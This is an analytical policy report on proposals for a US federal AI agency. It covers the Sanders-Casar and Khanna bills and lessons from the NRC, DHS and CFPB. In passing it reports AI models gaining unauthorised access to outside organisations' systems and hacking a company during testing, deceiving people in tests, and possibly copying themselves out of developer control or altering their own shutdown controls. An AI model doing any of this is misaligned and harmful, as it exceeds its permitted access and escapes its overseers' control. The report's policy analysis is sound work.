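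## The case for a new federal AI agency

Lawmakers who doubt that Commerce, the NSA or Energy would put safety first could create an agency that works only on AI risk. People have proposed one for more than a decade. Early proposals were mostly for offices that would advise other regulators, while the latest would let a cabinet department decide whether a company may build a model.

### From advice to licences

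Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in 2014. He worried mainly that agencies lacked expertise. Driverless cars, drones, surgical robots and automated trading each fell to a different agency, and each agency had to learn much the same technology. When drivers reported that their Toyotas were accelerating on their own, the road safety regulator had to borrow engineers from NASA to look for a fault in the electronics. Calo's commission would have employed such experts permanently and lent their knowledge to other agencies. It would not have written rules, at least at first.

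Public Knowledge, a public interest group, took a similar approach in 2018. According to Axios' *How an AI agency could help government wrangle autonomous machines*, its proposed authority would have helped existing regulators with shared problems such as bias and accountability, and looked for gaps in the law. The group did not ask for broad rulemaking powers. Congress would have had to create the authority, although a president could have set up parts of it by executive order.

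Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, argued in "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017) that people harmed by a complex algorithm may be unable to show what went wrong or who was responsible, so lawsuits and prosecutions would often fail. Drugs pose a similar problem, since a patient cannot tell by looking at a pill whether it is safe. Tutt therefore wanted an agency that would sort algorithms by risk and unpredictability, set standards, and require its approval before anyone could sell the most dangerous ones.

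In 2021 the economist Anton Korinek proposed an "AI Control Council". He distinguished between getting an AI system to do what its operator wants and making sure that what the operator wants is good for society. He argued that leaked Facebook documents showed a company could fail at the second while its system worked much as designed. In his view, existing regulators left gaps and mostly acted after harm had occurred. His council would have funded research on controlling AI, and audited and regulated advanced systems before they caused harm.

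The idea reached a much wider audience on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. Under his proposal, the agency could revoke licenses, and its safety tests would include whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control. Another witness, IBM's Christina Montgomery, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. Two years later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. People who cite his first testimony as proof that the industry wants a licensing agency should probably cite the second too.

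Academics were divided too. Eicher (2023), in *Academics Call for Dedicated Agency for AI Regulation*, reports on a panel held a few weeks after Altman's first appearance. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wanted government agencies to lead, with accounting firms and insurers helping to audit AI systems. Lee Tiedrich of Duke University wanted the government to make the best use of its existing agencies before creating another.

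### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed the most powerful AI agency so far. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026, three weeks after announcing it. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a cabinet-level agency with an advisory board of AI experts. The bill calls the agency the Department of Artificial Intelligence.

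The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that "advanced" means trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The pause could therefore stop a company from training a new model no larger than GPT-4, which was already three years old.

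According to Stan, the pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This addresses a weakness of new agencies, since companies keep building models during the years it takes to hire people and write regulations. It would also give developers a strong reason to want the department open quickly and to lobby for short, simple rules. But few agencies are ever fully staffed, and a president who refused to nominate a secretary, or a Senate that refused to confirm one, might keep the pause in force without another vote. In the sponsors' summary, the pause ends once the agency is "up and running", which is an easier condition to meet.

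In late September Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a rival plan, the Human Control Over AI Act. Earlier that month he had called for a regulator like those for nuclear energy and airplanes, Hindustan Times reports. His agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, according to a summary he gave CNBC, which Stan (2026) relays in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. The comparison below adds details of the Sanders-Casar bill from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

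| Stage | Sanders-Casar bill | Khanna's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The company needs a charter and submits a development plan to the department | The company needs a licence to train the model |
| During development | The department looks for dangerous capabilities and supervises their removal | Independent auditors inside each lab report to the agency, which sets standards for test environments and kill switches |
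| Before release | The department must give final approval | The company needs a licence to deploy the model, and extensive liability insurance |
| After release | The department continues to monitor the model | The agency audits frontier models |
| Banned | Superintelligence, permanently | Models that improve themselves or change their own shutdown controls, until safeguards exist and the agency approves |
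| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison; forced closure of the company | Criminal penalties for staff who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system |

Under what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", a company would have to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The sponsors compare the bill's prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Such penalties are easier to defend when the crime is clear. Someone building a nuclear weapon generally knows they are doing so, but an AI developer may not find out what a model can do until after training it.

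The definition of superintelligence has already changed once. The early September summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that some models already on sale met that test. The September 23 release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, narrows this to AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity. Under the new wording, the department would still have to decide which domains count and how to measure ability in them.

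Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify their own functions. Researchers have already found current models deceiving people in tests, so the ban, read strictly, could cover much of what the industry sells. Stan, working from the sponsors' longer summary, describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to watch for, which would be far easier to apply than a ban.

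Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee after the November elections.

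Someone can support the department without supporting the ban. Much of the criticism of the bill is about the ban or the pause and would not apply to an agency that licensed new models from its first day.

### The argument for a separate agency

Supporters give various reasons for a new agency, but most of them fit into an argument with four premises:

1. The most serious risks come from the model itself and do not belong to any one sector.
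2. Few people can test frontier models, so the government should employ them in one place.
3. When several agencies share a duty, each can wait for another to act.
4. A body with other goals will sometimes sacrifice safety to them.

Therefore, Congress should create one body whose only job is the safety of AI.

The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that the risk is general. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and a Meta model hacked another company, according to MeriTalk. All of this happened during testing, when no sector regulator had a reason to be watching. A single agency that learned of one company's faulty test environment could have told the others to check theirs. (Khanna's list of four companies leaves out Meta, though he may have meant it only as a set of examples.)

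The claim that AI risk is general holds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it supports an agency for frontier models. Other harms depend mostly on how people use a model, and sector regulators are better placed to judge those. The claim therefore gives much less support to an agency covering all AI.

Expertise is scarce. If the government divided CAISI's 20 to 30 employees among the roughly one dozen departments and offices with AI tasks under the June documents, each would get about two. Two people cannot test a model for hacking ability, biological knowledge and a tendency to evade controls. But the government could pool its testers without giving them any power over companies. Calo and Public Knowledge proposed roughly that, and CAISI's supporters want it now. The pool would also be incomplete, because some of the knowledge is secret and the NSA and the Energy Department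 would be unlikely to give up the people who have it.

The worry that each agency will wait for another to act is an example of the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985. In a simple version, *n* agencies learn of a dangerous model and any one of them could deal with it. Each would suffer a loss *b* if nobody acted, and an agency that acted would suffer a smaller loss *c*. If the agencies decide separately and in the same way, they settle where acting and waiting are equally attractive, which happens when the chance that all the others wait is *c/b*. The chance that nobody acts is then (*c/b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). If *c* is a quarter of *b*, nobody acts about 6 percent of the time with two agencies and about 21 percent with eight, whereas a single agency would always act.

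Real agencies can talk to each other, and the White House can tell one of them to act first. The model also assumes that every agency has the power to act, but none had it during OpenAI's test in July. Where agencies do share a power, Congress could stop them waiting for each other by putting an existing department in charge, so this premise supports making a single agency responsible more than it supports creating a new one.

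The premise about competing goals does favour a new body, since an agency with only one goal would not have the conflicts that Commerce and the NSA face. It could still make bad trade-offs, because the public would blame it for a disaster it allowed but hardly notice a useful product it delayed. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, says more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. He was criticising the ban in ITIF (2026), but a cautious regulator could cause some of the same losses by refusing individual models. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring the agency to publish its reasons for refusing a model and an estimate of what people would lose without it.

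Together, the premises make a reasonable case for giving one body power over frontier models. The argument that this body should be new depends mostly on the claim about competing goals, and on a judgement that Congress could not write a law strict enough to make Commerce ignore its competing goals.

### Objections and replies

House Speaker Mike Johnson doubts that the government should regulate AI at all, because Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people developing it. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reports this alongside Khanna's complaint that technology companies "count on the tech illiteracy of the elected class". Both men seem to think that members of Congress know too little about the technology. But Congress is also less qualified than engineers to design an aircraft, so it gave an agency the staff to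 check the designs. Johnson's objection is stronger against lawmakers writing technical details into a statute than against an expert agency.

AI also has no obvious boundary. Spam filters, medical scanners and chatbots all use it, so an AI agency could end up regulating most of the economy. Castro, who then led the Center for Data Innovation, argued in 2023 that the government should regulate sectors rather than technologies, with separate rules for uses such as driving or diagnosis. Supporters of an agency reply that nearly all of these products would be exempt if it covered only models trained with more than a set number of operations. This threshold solves most of the problem of covering too much, but it can miss dangerous models, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, and a small model trained on the right data might be dangerous in biology.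 An agency could use the threshold to decide which models to examine first, then regulate them based on its test results.

A single regulator may be easier for the industry to capture, because a company has to win over only one set of officials. Senator Josh Hawley told Altman in 2023 that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. But within four months he and Senator Richard Blumenthal had proposed an independent body to license advanced models. Dividing the work among agencies offers limited protection, since an office with two AI specialists may depend on companies even more than a large agency would. Journalists and congressional committees can also watch one agency more easily than twelve.

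Khanna's embedded auditors could have seen the warning signs that OpenAI missed in May. But people who spend every day in a company's offices may come to see its problems as its staff do, so the agency would need to move them between companies. Khanna says he based his plan on talks with safety non-profits, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead of on what executives asked for, which offers some protection against industry influence. But if the agency then hired mostly from those groups, companies could complain that the non-profits had captured it.

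Conservative critics worry more about politicians than about companies. A column in Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous, but warns that a cabinet-level regulator with power over which systems may proceed would become politicised. A president could delay a company that had criticised him. The danger is serious, and the Supreme Court's ruling in June makes it harder to prevent. But it already exists without a new agency, since Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June while the company was in a legal dispute with the administration. Published standards and a quick appeal to a court would make abuse harder, whichever body had the power.

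Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has opposed licensing since Altman first asked for it. He and Neil Chilson argued in 2023 against an "FDA for algorithms", partly because licences tend to protect established companies from new competitors. A fixed application cost would favour larger companies in this way. If it were $10 million, it would equal 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company earning $5 billion and 20 percent for one earning $50 million. Khanna's insurance requirement could be worse for a new company, because insurers might charge a very high price or refuse to cover a company with no track record.

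Congress could exempt small developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, does this. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, when offered to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with no customers could train a model that helps people make weapons and still be exempt. It might be better to keep the same safety tests for everyone and have the government pay for a small company's first one.

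Thierer also thinks rules can discourage companies from exceeding the minimum. He told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies might all aim for the lowest acceptable standard, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". He was talking about the shutdown bill, but the concern is at least as strong for a licence, which a company can show customers as evidence of safety. Insurance could help if insurers charged careful companies less. It would help more if a licence gave no protection from lawsuits, so that a company that met the minimum would still have to pay for any disaster it caused.

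One agency's mistake would also affect every model it approved. If its test for hacking ability missed a flaw, every developer's model could pass with that flaw. Suppose one team of testers finds 80 percent of dangerous flaws. A second team with the same success rate, working independently, would raise the total to 96 percent. Two teams using the same test would miss the same flaws, so to get this gain the agency would have to pay outsiders to choose their own methods. A single regulator could do that, but an agency that has just approved a model has little reason to pay someone to look for flaws it missed.

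Finally, rules may not keep up as the technology changes. Reason blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry, while Shneiderman says in Eicher that regulation has often triggered innovation. Both have surely happened, so it matters more who can change the rules and how quickly. An agency can usually revise a regulation faster than Congress can amend a statute, though it may still take a year or more. The Sanders-Casar bill, as Stan describes it, seems to give up this advantage. It creates an agency partly to judge which work should stop, but then makes that decision depend on a fixed number of operations.

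### Choices that change the balance

Much depends on whether Congress chooses a cabinet department or a commission. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who testified alongside Altman in 2023, wanted a cabinet-level agency, as Sanders and Casar do now. A secretary can act within hours and has direct access to the president. A commission is no longer assured of much independence from the White House, but its members would have to vote in front of one another, and requiring votes from both parties could protect companies from a political vendetta.

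A commission would be badly suited to handling an emergency, such as an escaped AI agent attacking a hospital on a Saturday night. Congress could let one official issue an emergency order and require the full commission to confirm it within a few days. The commission would handle licences and general rules from the start, since these can wait. This seems better than relying entirely on either a single official or a commission, but it would work only if the official could act even when the president had let the commission's quorum lapse.

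When the regulator is slow or unsure, licensing holds a model back, while inspection lets it go ahead. Licensing is therefore safer with a weak agency but much more burdensome for everyone else. It also requires the agency to know what a passing result looks like. Khanna's comparison with aviation is of limited help here. Aviation regulators can ask a manufacturer to show that a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody knows how to calculate such a figure for a frontier model, so a licence would rest on the judgement of whoever read the test results.

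Inspections require less agreement about what is safe than licences do. Inspectors can check whether a test environment is cut off from the internet, whether the logs are complete and whether anyone read them. Proper isolation and monitoring might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. An agency could begin with inspections and incident reports, then require licences for the kinds of models that caused the most trouble. But a dangerous model could appear before licensing begins, which is why Sanders and Casar would start with a pause.

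Almost every objection to a new agency depends partly on its scope. Tutt's regulator would have covered many kinds of algorithm, so it would have needed to know about loans, cars and medicine. An agency limited to catastrophic risks from frontier models would deal with far fewer companies and could leave existing regulators alone. Critics would have less to fear from it, but it would do nothing for many people whose complaints about AI involve fake images, lost jobs or electricity bills. Lawmakers who want those people's votes may add these subjects to the bill. If the agency then opened with 100 testers and had to address all of those complaints, it might have few testers left to watch the frontier developers.

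## What earlier agencies show about a single regulator

Supporters of a single AI regulator expect it to notice dangers sooner and act on them faster than a dozen departments would. Congress has tried similar approaches to nuclear power, domestic security and consumer finance, and auditors and scholars have since examined the results. None of these cases was a controlled experiment, because nobody kept the old arrangement running alongside the new one.

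### Nuclear power

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so tightening a safety rule raised the cost of the technology it was promoting. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over regulation, critics in the 1960s thought the AEC's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting.

Congress split the AEC without a reactor accident forcing it to. In 1971 a federal court found that the AEC had not properly applied a new environmental law, and hearings the next year showed that some of its experts doubted the emergency cooling systems. Energy policy became urgent when Arab oil producers began an embargo in October 1973. President Nixon wanted one agency to research every kind of energy. It would take over the AEC's laboratories and leave the regulators in a separate agency, which suited both people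 who wanted more reactors and those who wanted fewer.

Nixon proposed the split on June 29, 1973. President Ford signed it into law on October 11, 1974, and the NRC opened 100 days later (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). It could open so quickly because most of its staff came from the AEC's regulatory side.

The NRC inherited the power to license reactors. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, the new law also required directors and responsible officers of nuclear firms to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, and set a civil penalty for knowingly failing to do so.

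Two months after the NRC opened, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the cables that controlled two reactors. The NRC issued detailed fire rules in 1980. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. An NRC inspector raised concerns, but no effective warning reached other plants. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse incident, a very similar sequence of events melted part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

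President Carter's commission, led by John Kemeny, found that the NRC had put licensing plants ahead of overall safety. It also thought some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived the split. The NRC then set up an office to study incidents across the industry and extended its programme of stationing inspectors permanently at plants.

Even so, in 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant postpone a safety inspection by several weeks. The inspection found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in 2004 that the NRC should have spotted the corrosion. This counts against the argument that an agency with only one job would have no competing goals.

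The NRC's overall safety record is still good. As far as anyone knows, no accident at an American commercial reactor has killed a member of the public. Some of the credit belongs to a private body that the utilities founded after Three Mile Island to inspect one another's plants. Critics also point out that the NRC approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, although high construction costs and weak demand for electricity explain much of the gap.

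### Homeland security

Before September 2001, border inspectors worked for the Treasury, the Justice Department or the Agriculture Department, depending on whether they checked goods, people or plants. The Coast Guard belonged to the Transportation Department. Early in 2001, a national commission had recommended merging several of these bodies, with little effect.

After the attacks of September 11, President George W. Bush first appointed a White House coordinator, Tom Ridge, who had a small staff and no direct control over the departments. His position was much like that of the Super Intelligence Force. Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill for a full department that October, and Bush resisted it until June 6, 2002, when he proposed his own. The Washington Post later reported that a handful of aides had drafted the plan in secret, to keep cabinet secretaries from defending their territory.

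Congress then argued for months about the employment rights of some 170,000 staff. Bush signed the law on November 25, soon after the midterm elections, and most of the agencies moved into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) on March 1, 2003.

The new secretary got the existing powers of 22 agencies and a duty to analyse intelligence about threats to the country. But the law left out the FBI and the CIA, and one of the best-known failures before the attacks was between those two agencies. The CIA had learned that two of the future hijackers might be in the United States and did not make sure the FBI knew in time. In January 2003, before most of the department's staff had arrived, Bush announced that a separate centre under the CIA's director would combine intelligence on terrorism, the job many people thought the department was meant to do.

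The merger that created the Department of Homeland Security has taken decades. The department began consolidating its duplicate personnel systems in 2003, and GAO was still finding gaps in them many years later, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Homeland Security*, a repost of a GAO summary. GAO also put the department on its list of high-risk government operations in 2003. By 2017 a GAO official saw a lot of progress towards a unified department, but it remained on the list, according to Federal News Network's *Rebecca Gambler* (2017).

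GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2025) still lists the department's computer systems and financial management as high-risk, and counts 459 recommendations open that March. The count shows how long the administrative work lasts, though it is a poor measure of failure because a huge department attracts many audits. Some of that work may also be undone. HSToday's *DHS Acquisition Costs Rise by $11.4B as Programs Adapt to Changing Conditions* reports that in October 2025 the department dissolved an office that oversaw its largest purchases.

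The Federal Emergency Management Agency reported directly to the president until 2003, when it became part of the Department of Homeland Security. The new department focused on terrorism, and the agency lost staff, money and some of its role in preparing for disasters. Congressional inquiries blamed its slow response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 partly on these changes, along with poor leadership and failures by state and local officials. In 2006 Congress gave the agency back some of its functions and independence.

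It is probably impossible to say how much the merger that created the Department of Homeland Security helped prevent another attack on the scale of September 11. None has occurred since, but airlines also strengthened cockpit doors, the FBI changed its priorities and the United States fought wars abroad.

An AI agency built around CAISI would have far less to merge than DHS did. Kelly's *Paths to an AI Agency* examined the origins of 13 federal bodies and found that most were formed by combining existing units. It also found that large agencies were harder to create and could cause confusion if their scope was vague. The study is a four-week student project with hand-picked cases, but the history of DHS fits its findings well.

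### Consumer finance

Before the 2008 financial crisis, seven federal agencies shared the main powers to protect borrowers and savers, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Most of them gave higher priority to keeping banks solvent. The Federal Reserve had been able to ban unfair mortgage practices since 1994, but it issued broad rules only in July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed.

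Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a single agency for consumer financial products in 2007. The financial crisis made the idea politically feasible, and President Obama proposed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) on June 17, 2009. He signed the law creating it on July 21, 2010, and the bureau took over its powers exactly a year later, but it could not fully supervise payday lenders and other non-banks without a director. Forty-four Republican senators had promised to block any nominee until Congress weakened the bureau's structure, so in January 2012 Obama appointed Richard Cordray without the Senate's approval while it was away.

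The CFPB could write rules, examine banks with more than $10 billion in assets, sue companies and collect complaints. Its supporters gave it one director, whom the president could dismiss only for cause, and money from the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations.

By its own count, the CFPB had won roughly $20 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and other relief for consumers by 2025. *Does CFPB Oversight Crimp Credit?*, by Andreas Fuster, Matthew Plosser and James Vickery, offers better evidence of the bureau's effects. It compares banks above and below the $10 billion asset threshold for CFPB supervision, before and after the bureau opened. CFPB supervision reduced lending in a market that mainly serves riskier borrowers, but it also made borrowers who had fallen behind less likely to fall seriously behind. The bureau seems to have changed what banks did, while making loans harder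 to get for some people who wanted them.

The CFPB was less effective at spotting problems early. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2013 that Wells Fargo's staff were under pressure to open unwanted accounts, nearly three years before the CFPB fined the bank over the practice.

### The CFPB since 2025

In one week of February 2025, acting directors chosen by Trump issued three orders that stopped almost all of the bureau's work. Federal Reserve OIG's *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a report by the bureau's inspector general, finds that staff paused 80 investigations and 274 examinations. In one two-week pay period the bureau paid the equivalent of 1,447 employees not to work. After the bureau told its complaint database contractor that it was ending the contract, consumers' complaints stopped reaching companies for 16 days. Staff did not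 find out until they returned to work in March.

That April the acting director, Russell Vought, tried to dismiss 87 percent of the 1,623 employees. A judge stopped him the next day. A plan approved in March 2026 would have kept 556, about a third of the earlier total, but an appeals court blocked the bureau from carrying it out immediately, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash* (2026). In July both sides agreed to pause most of the case until the Senate confirmed a new director or until January 4, 2027, whichever came first. Vought's term as acting director expired in August. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Paoletta becomes CFPB Acting Director* (2026) reports that his deputy, Mark Paoletta, replaced him. Paoletta and two other lawyers had earlier concluded that 207 people could do the bureau's work.

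The courts have preserved most of the bureau's jobs, but the bureau is doing much less work. It completed 200 examinations in 2024 and scheduled 64 for 2026. By August 2025 it had dropped 17 of its 34 active enforcement cases, and it cannot bring 16 of those again, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *GAO issues initial report addressing CFPB reorganization and downsizing efforts* (2026).

The CFPB's independent funding was meant to stop Congress from starving the bureau, but it gave less protection than its designers had hoped. Congress cut the most the bureau could receive from 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses to 6.5 percent. The Justice Department then argued that no money was available because the Federal Reserve was running a loss, and Vought declined to ask for any. The arrangement made no provision for a director who would refuse the money. Three federal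 district courts have rejected the department's reading of the law, the latest on September 25, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation Of CFPB Funding Statute*.

Vought (2026) defended the cuts in *Testimony of the Honorable Russell T. Vought*, telling senators that the bureau had been "weaponized" and had gone far beyond its legal mandate. In a letter that GAO published, Paoletta accused the bureau of extracting penalties from industries it disliked, such as payday lending, without showing harm to consumers. He added that Congress had agreed by cutting the budget. On this view, an elected president corrected an agency that had misused its power.

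Even someone who accepts that view has reason to worry about what it implies for AI. Congress had moved powers from seven agencies into the CFPB, so a single official could halt nearly all use of those powers with an email. The law firm Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated, But The Consumer Financial Services Protection Enforcement Ecosystem* (2026) describes private lawyers and other government bodies taking up work the bureau has left. They can do that because people who lose money usually know it and can sue. Others may not be able to step in for an AI regulator in the same way, because people outside an AI company may not know that its test environment leaks.

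### How long it takes

One way to compare these timetables with AI progress is to use the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the doubling time for this length at roughly four months. The last row below applies that rate to the time each agency took to open.

| | NRC | DHS | CFPB |
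|---|---|---|---|
| President's proposal | June 29, 1973 | June 6, 2002 | June 17, 2009 |
| Law signed | October 11, 1974 | November 25, 2002 | July 21, 2010 |
| Agency opened | January 19, 1975 | March 1, 2003 | July 21, 2011 |
| Months from proposal to law | 15.4 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Months from law to opening | 3.3 | 3.2 | 12.0 |
| Total months | 18.7 | 8.8 | 25.1 |
| Growth in AI task length over that time | About 26 times | About 5 times | About 77 times |

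The tasks are mostly in software, the trend may slow, and a model that can work 26 times longer is not 26 times as dangerous. But a law based on what models could do when it was proposed would probably be out of date by the time the agency opened. This is a reason to let the agency change its own thresholds and tests.

An AI agency proposed by the president when the new Congress meets in January 2027 would open in September 2027 if it took as long to go from proposal to opening as DHS did. It would open in July 2028 if it took as long as the NRC, and in February 2029, after the next president's inauguration, if it took as long as the CFPB.

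These examples also include only agencies that were successfully created. Congress debated a consumer protection agency for most of the 1970s, and the House rejected it in 1978. Presidents used to be able to create agencies faster by using a power to reorganise the government. Nixon used it to set up the Environmental Protection Agency in under five months in 1970, but Congress let the power lapse in 1984.

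### Why new agencies are often weak

Terry Moe, a political scientist, explains many of these weaknesses in "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989). An agency's supporters rarely have enough votes to pass the bill they want, so they bargain with opponents, who ask for features that make the agency less effective. Supporters also know they will lose power one day, so they write detailed rules and restrictions that stop a future president from controlling the agency but also stop it from adapting.

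One of Moe's examples is workplace safety. Business groups did not want a strong regulator, and in 1970 Congress put the inspectors in the Labor Department, the researchers in the health department, and the judges who rule on disputed fines in a separate commission.

The CFPB fits the theory closely. Its opponents won an exemption for most car dealers, left smaller banks with their old examiners, and let a council of other regulators overturn its rules by a two-thirds vote. Its supporters protected the director from dismissal and gave the bureau separate funding. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the director's protection, one of the supporters' main safeguards, while the opponents' restrictions remained.

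Amy Zegart's *Flawed by Design* (1999) argues that conflict over the design of national security agencies is mainly among existing departments. Fewer interest groups care about these agencies than about domestic ones, and most members of Congress have little to gain from them. When Congress created the CIA in 1947, the armed services wanted to keep their own intelligence units and helped to make the new agency weak. Zegart found that such early defects tend to last.

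A single AI regulator would attract both kinds of opposition, because companies have a great deal at stake and so do the NSA and the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act provides no money for its office and allows its thresholds to rise but not fall. Both features look like the compromises Moe describes, but there is no public evidence that opponents asked for either, and haste could explain the missing money.

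A weak agency may not last long enough to improve. David Lewis, another political scientist, found that 62 percent of the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 no longer existed by 1997. His count includes bureaus and offices as well as large departments, and the large departments survive much better. The risk of being abolished rose when an agency's political opponents came to power, and agencies more insulated from the president lasted longer. That insulation is now harder to provide. The Supreme Court allowed Trump to remove an FTC commissioner and then, in 2026, let stand his dismissal of a member of the National Labor Relations Board, as The New Republic's *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power Over Independent Agencies* (2026) reports.

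The CFPB also shows that a president can stop most of an agency's work without abolishing it. This would be harder with a licensing agency. Utilities cannot run reactors without a licence, so if a president stopped the NRC's work, the industry would soon demand that he restart it. Banks had no such reason to defend the CFPB, because they could keep lending without its examinations. An AI agency that only inspected companies would be in much the same position as the CFPB. If it licensed models, the industry would help keep it open, but would mostly want quick approvals.

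### Where the comparisons fail

There are few nuclear plants, and each takes a utility years to build. The utility cannot copy a plant or hide it from an inspector who works there every day. Frontier AI developers are also few, so the comparison is better than it first looks. But a developer can copy a model in hours, run it on rented computers and keep it for internal use.

DHS mainly runs border posts, ships, airport checkpoints and the like, so its history offers little guidance on supervising a private company, though it offers a lot on merging payrolls. In consumer finance, harm is common and easy to count. The CFPB received about 897,000 complaints in June 2026, and although many may be trivial or mistaken, an examiner can search them for patterns. A regulator looking for signs that a developer might lose control of a model would have only a few dozen incidents to study, many of which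 the developer had missed.

Congress created DHS and the CFPB after disasters that almost every voter had heard of. It created the NRC in response to a conflict of interest and a series of warnings, which makes the NRC the closest match of the three for AI in 2026. The NRC took almost three times as long as DHS to get from proposal to law. The Hugging Face attack resembles the Browns Ferry fire more than September 11, because it was an alarming failure with no known deaths. Even though nuclear power already had a dedicated regulator, detailed fire rules took five years after Browns Ferry.

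## What stands in the way of a new agency

Presidents proposed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Homeland Security and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and helped pass the laws that created them. Trump has not proposed an AI agency and says AI needs little regulation. A bill to create one would also have to get past committee chairs who might lose influence and a Senate where a minority can block most bills.

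### What committee chairs could lose

Companies that care about an agency also have reason to care about the committee chair who can summon its leaders and rewrite its powers. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees both the FTC and the standards institute that houses CAISI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025). If Congress moved CAISI to a new department overseen by a different committee, the Commerce chair would lose much of the claim to write the next AI law.

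The House Science Committee is in a similar position. Zoe Lofgren, the California Democrat who is likely to lead it from January, names AI as one of her three legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*.

A congressional committee chair would gain influence if the committee won oversight of the new agency, so chairs can support an agency in principle and still fight over the details. More chairs could claim oversight of a broad agency than of a narrow one. In the House, the speaker can send a bill to several committees at once, and each can delay it unless the speaker sets a deadline.

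Congress created the Department of Homeland Security despite these rivalries, partly by letting committees keep much of their old oversight. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that the department's leaders answered to 88 committees and subcommittees. Something similar could happen to an AI agency, whose few testers would then spend much of their time preparing testimony.

### The dispute over a select committee

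So far, Congress has mostly argued about a new committee. A select committee is a panel that a chamber sets up for a particular subject, often temporarily. It can usually investigate and make recommendations, but it can write bills only if the chamber lets it.

On September 9, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the leaders of both parties to set up a select committee in the Senate when the new Congress begins. He wanted it to have members and leaders from both parties, hold subpoena power and recommend legislation, according to *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from his office. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also filed a resolution to create the committee.

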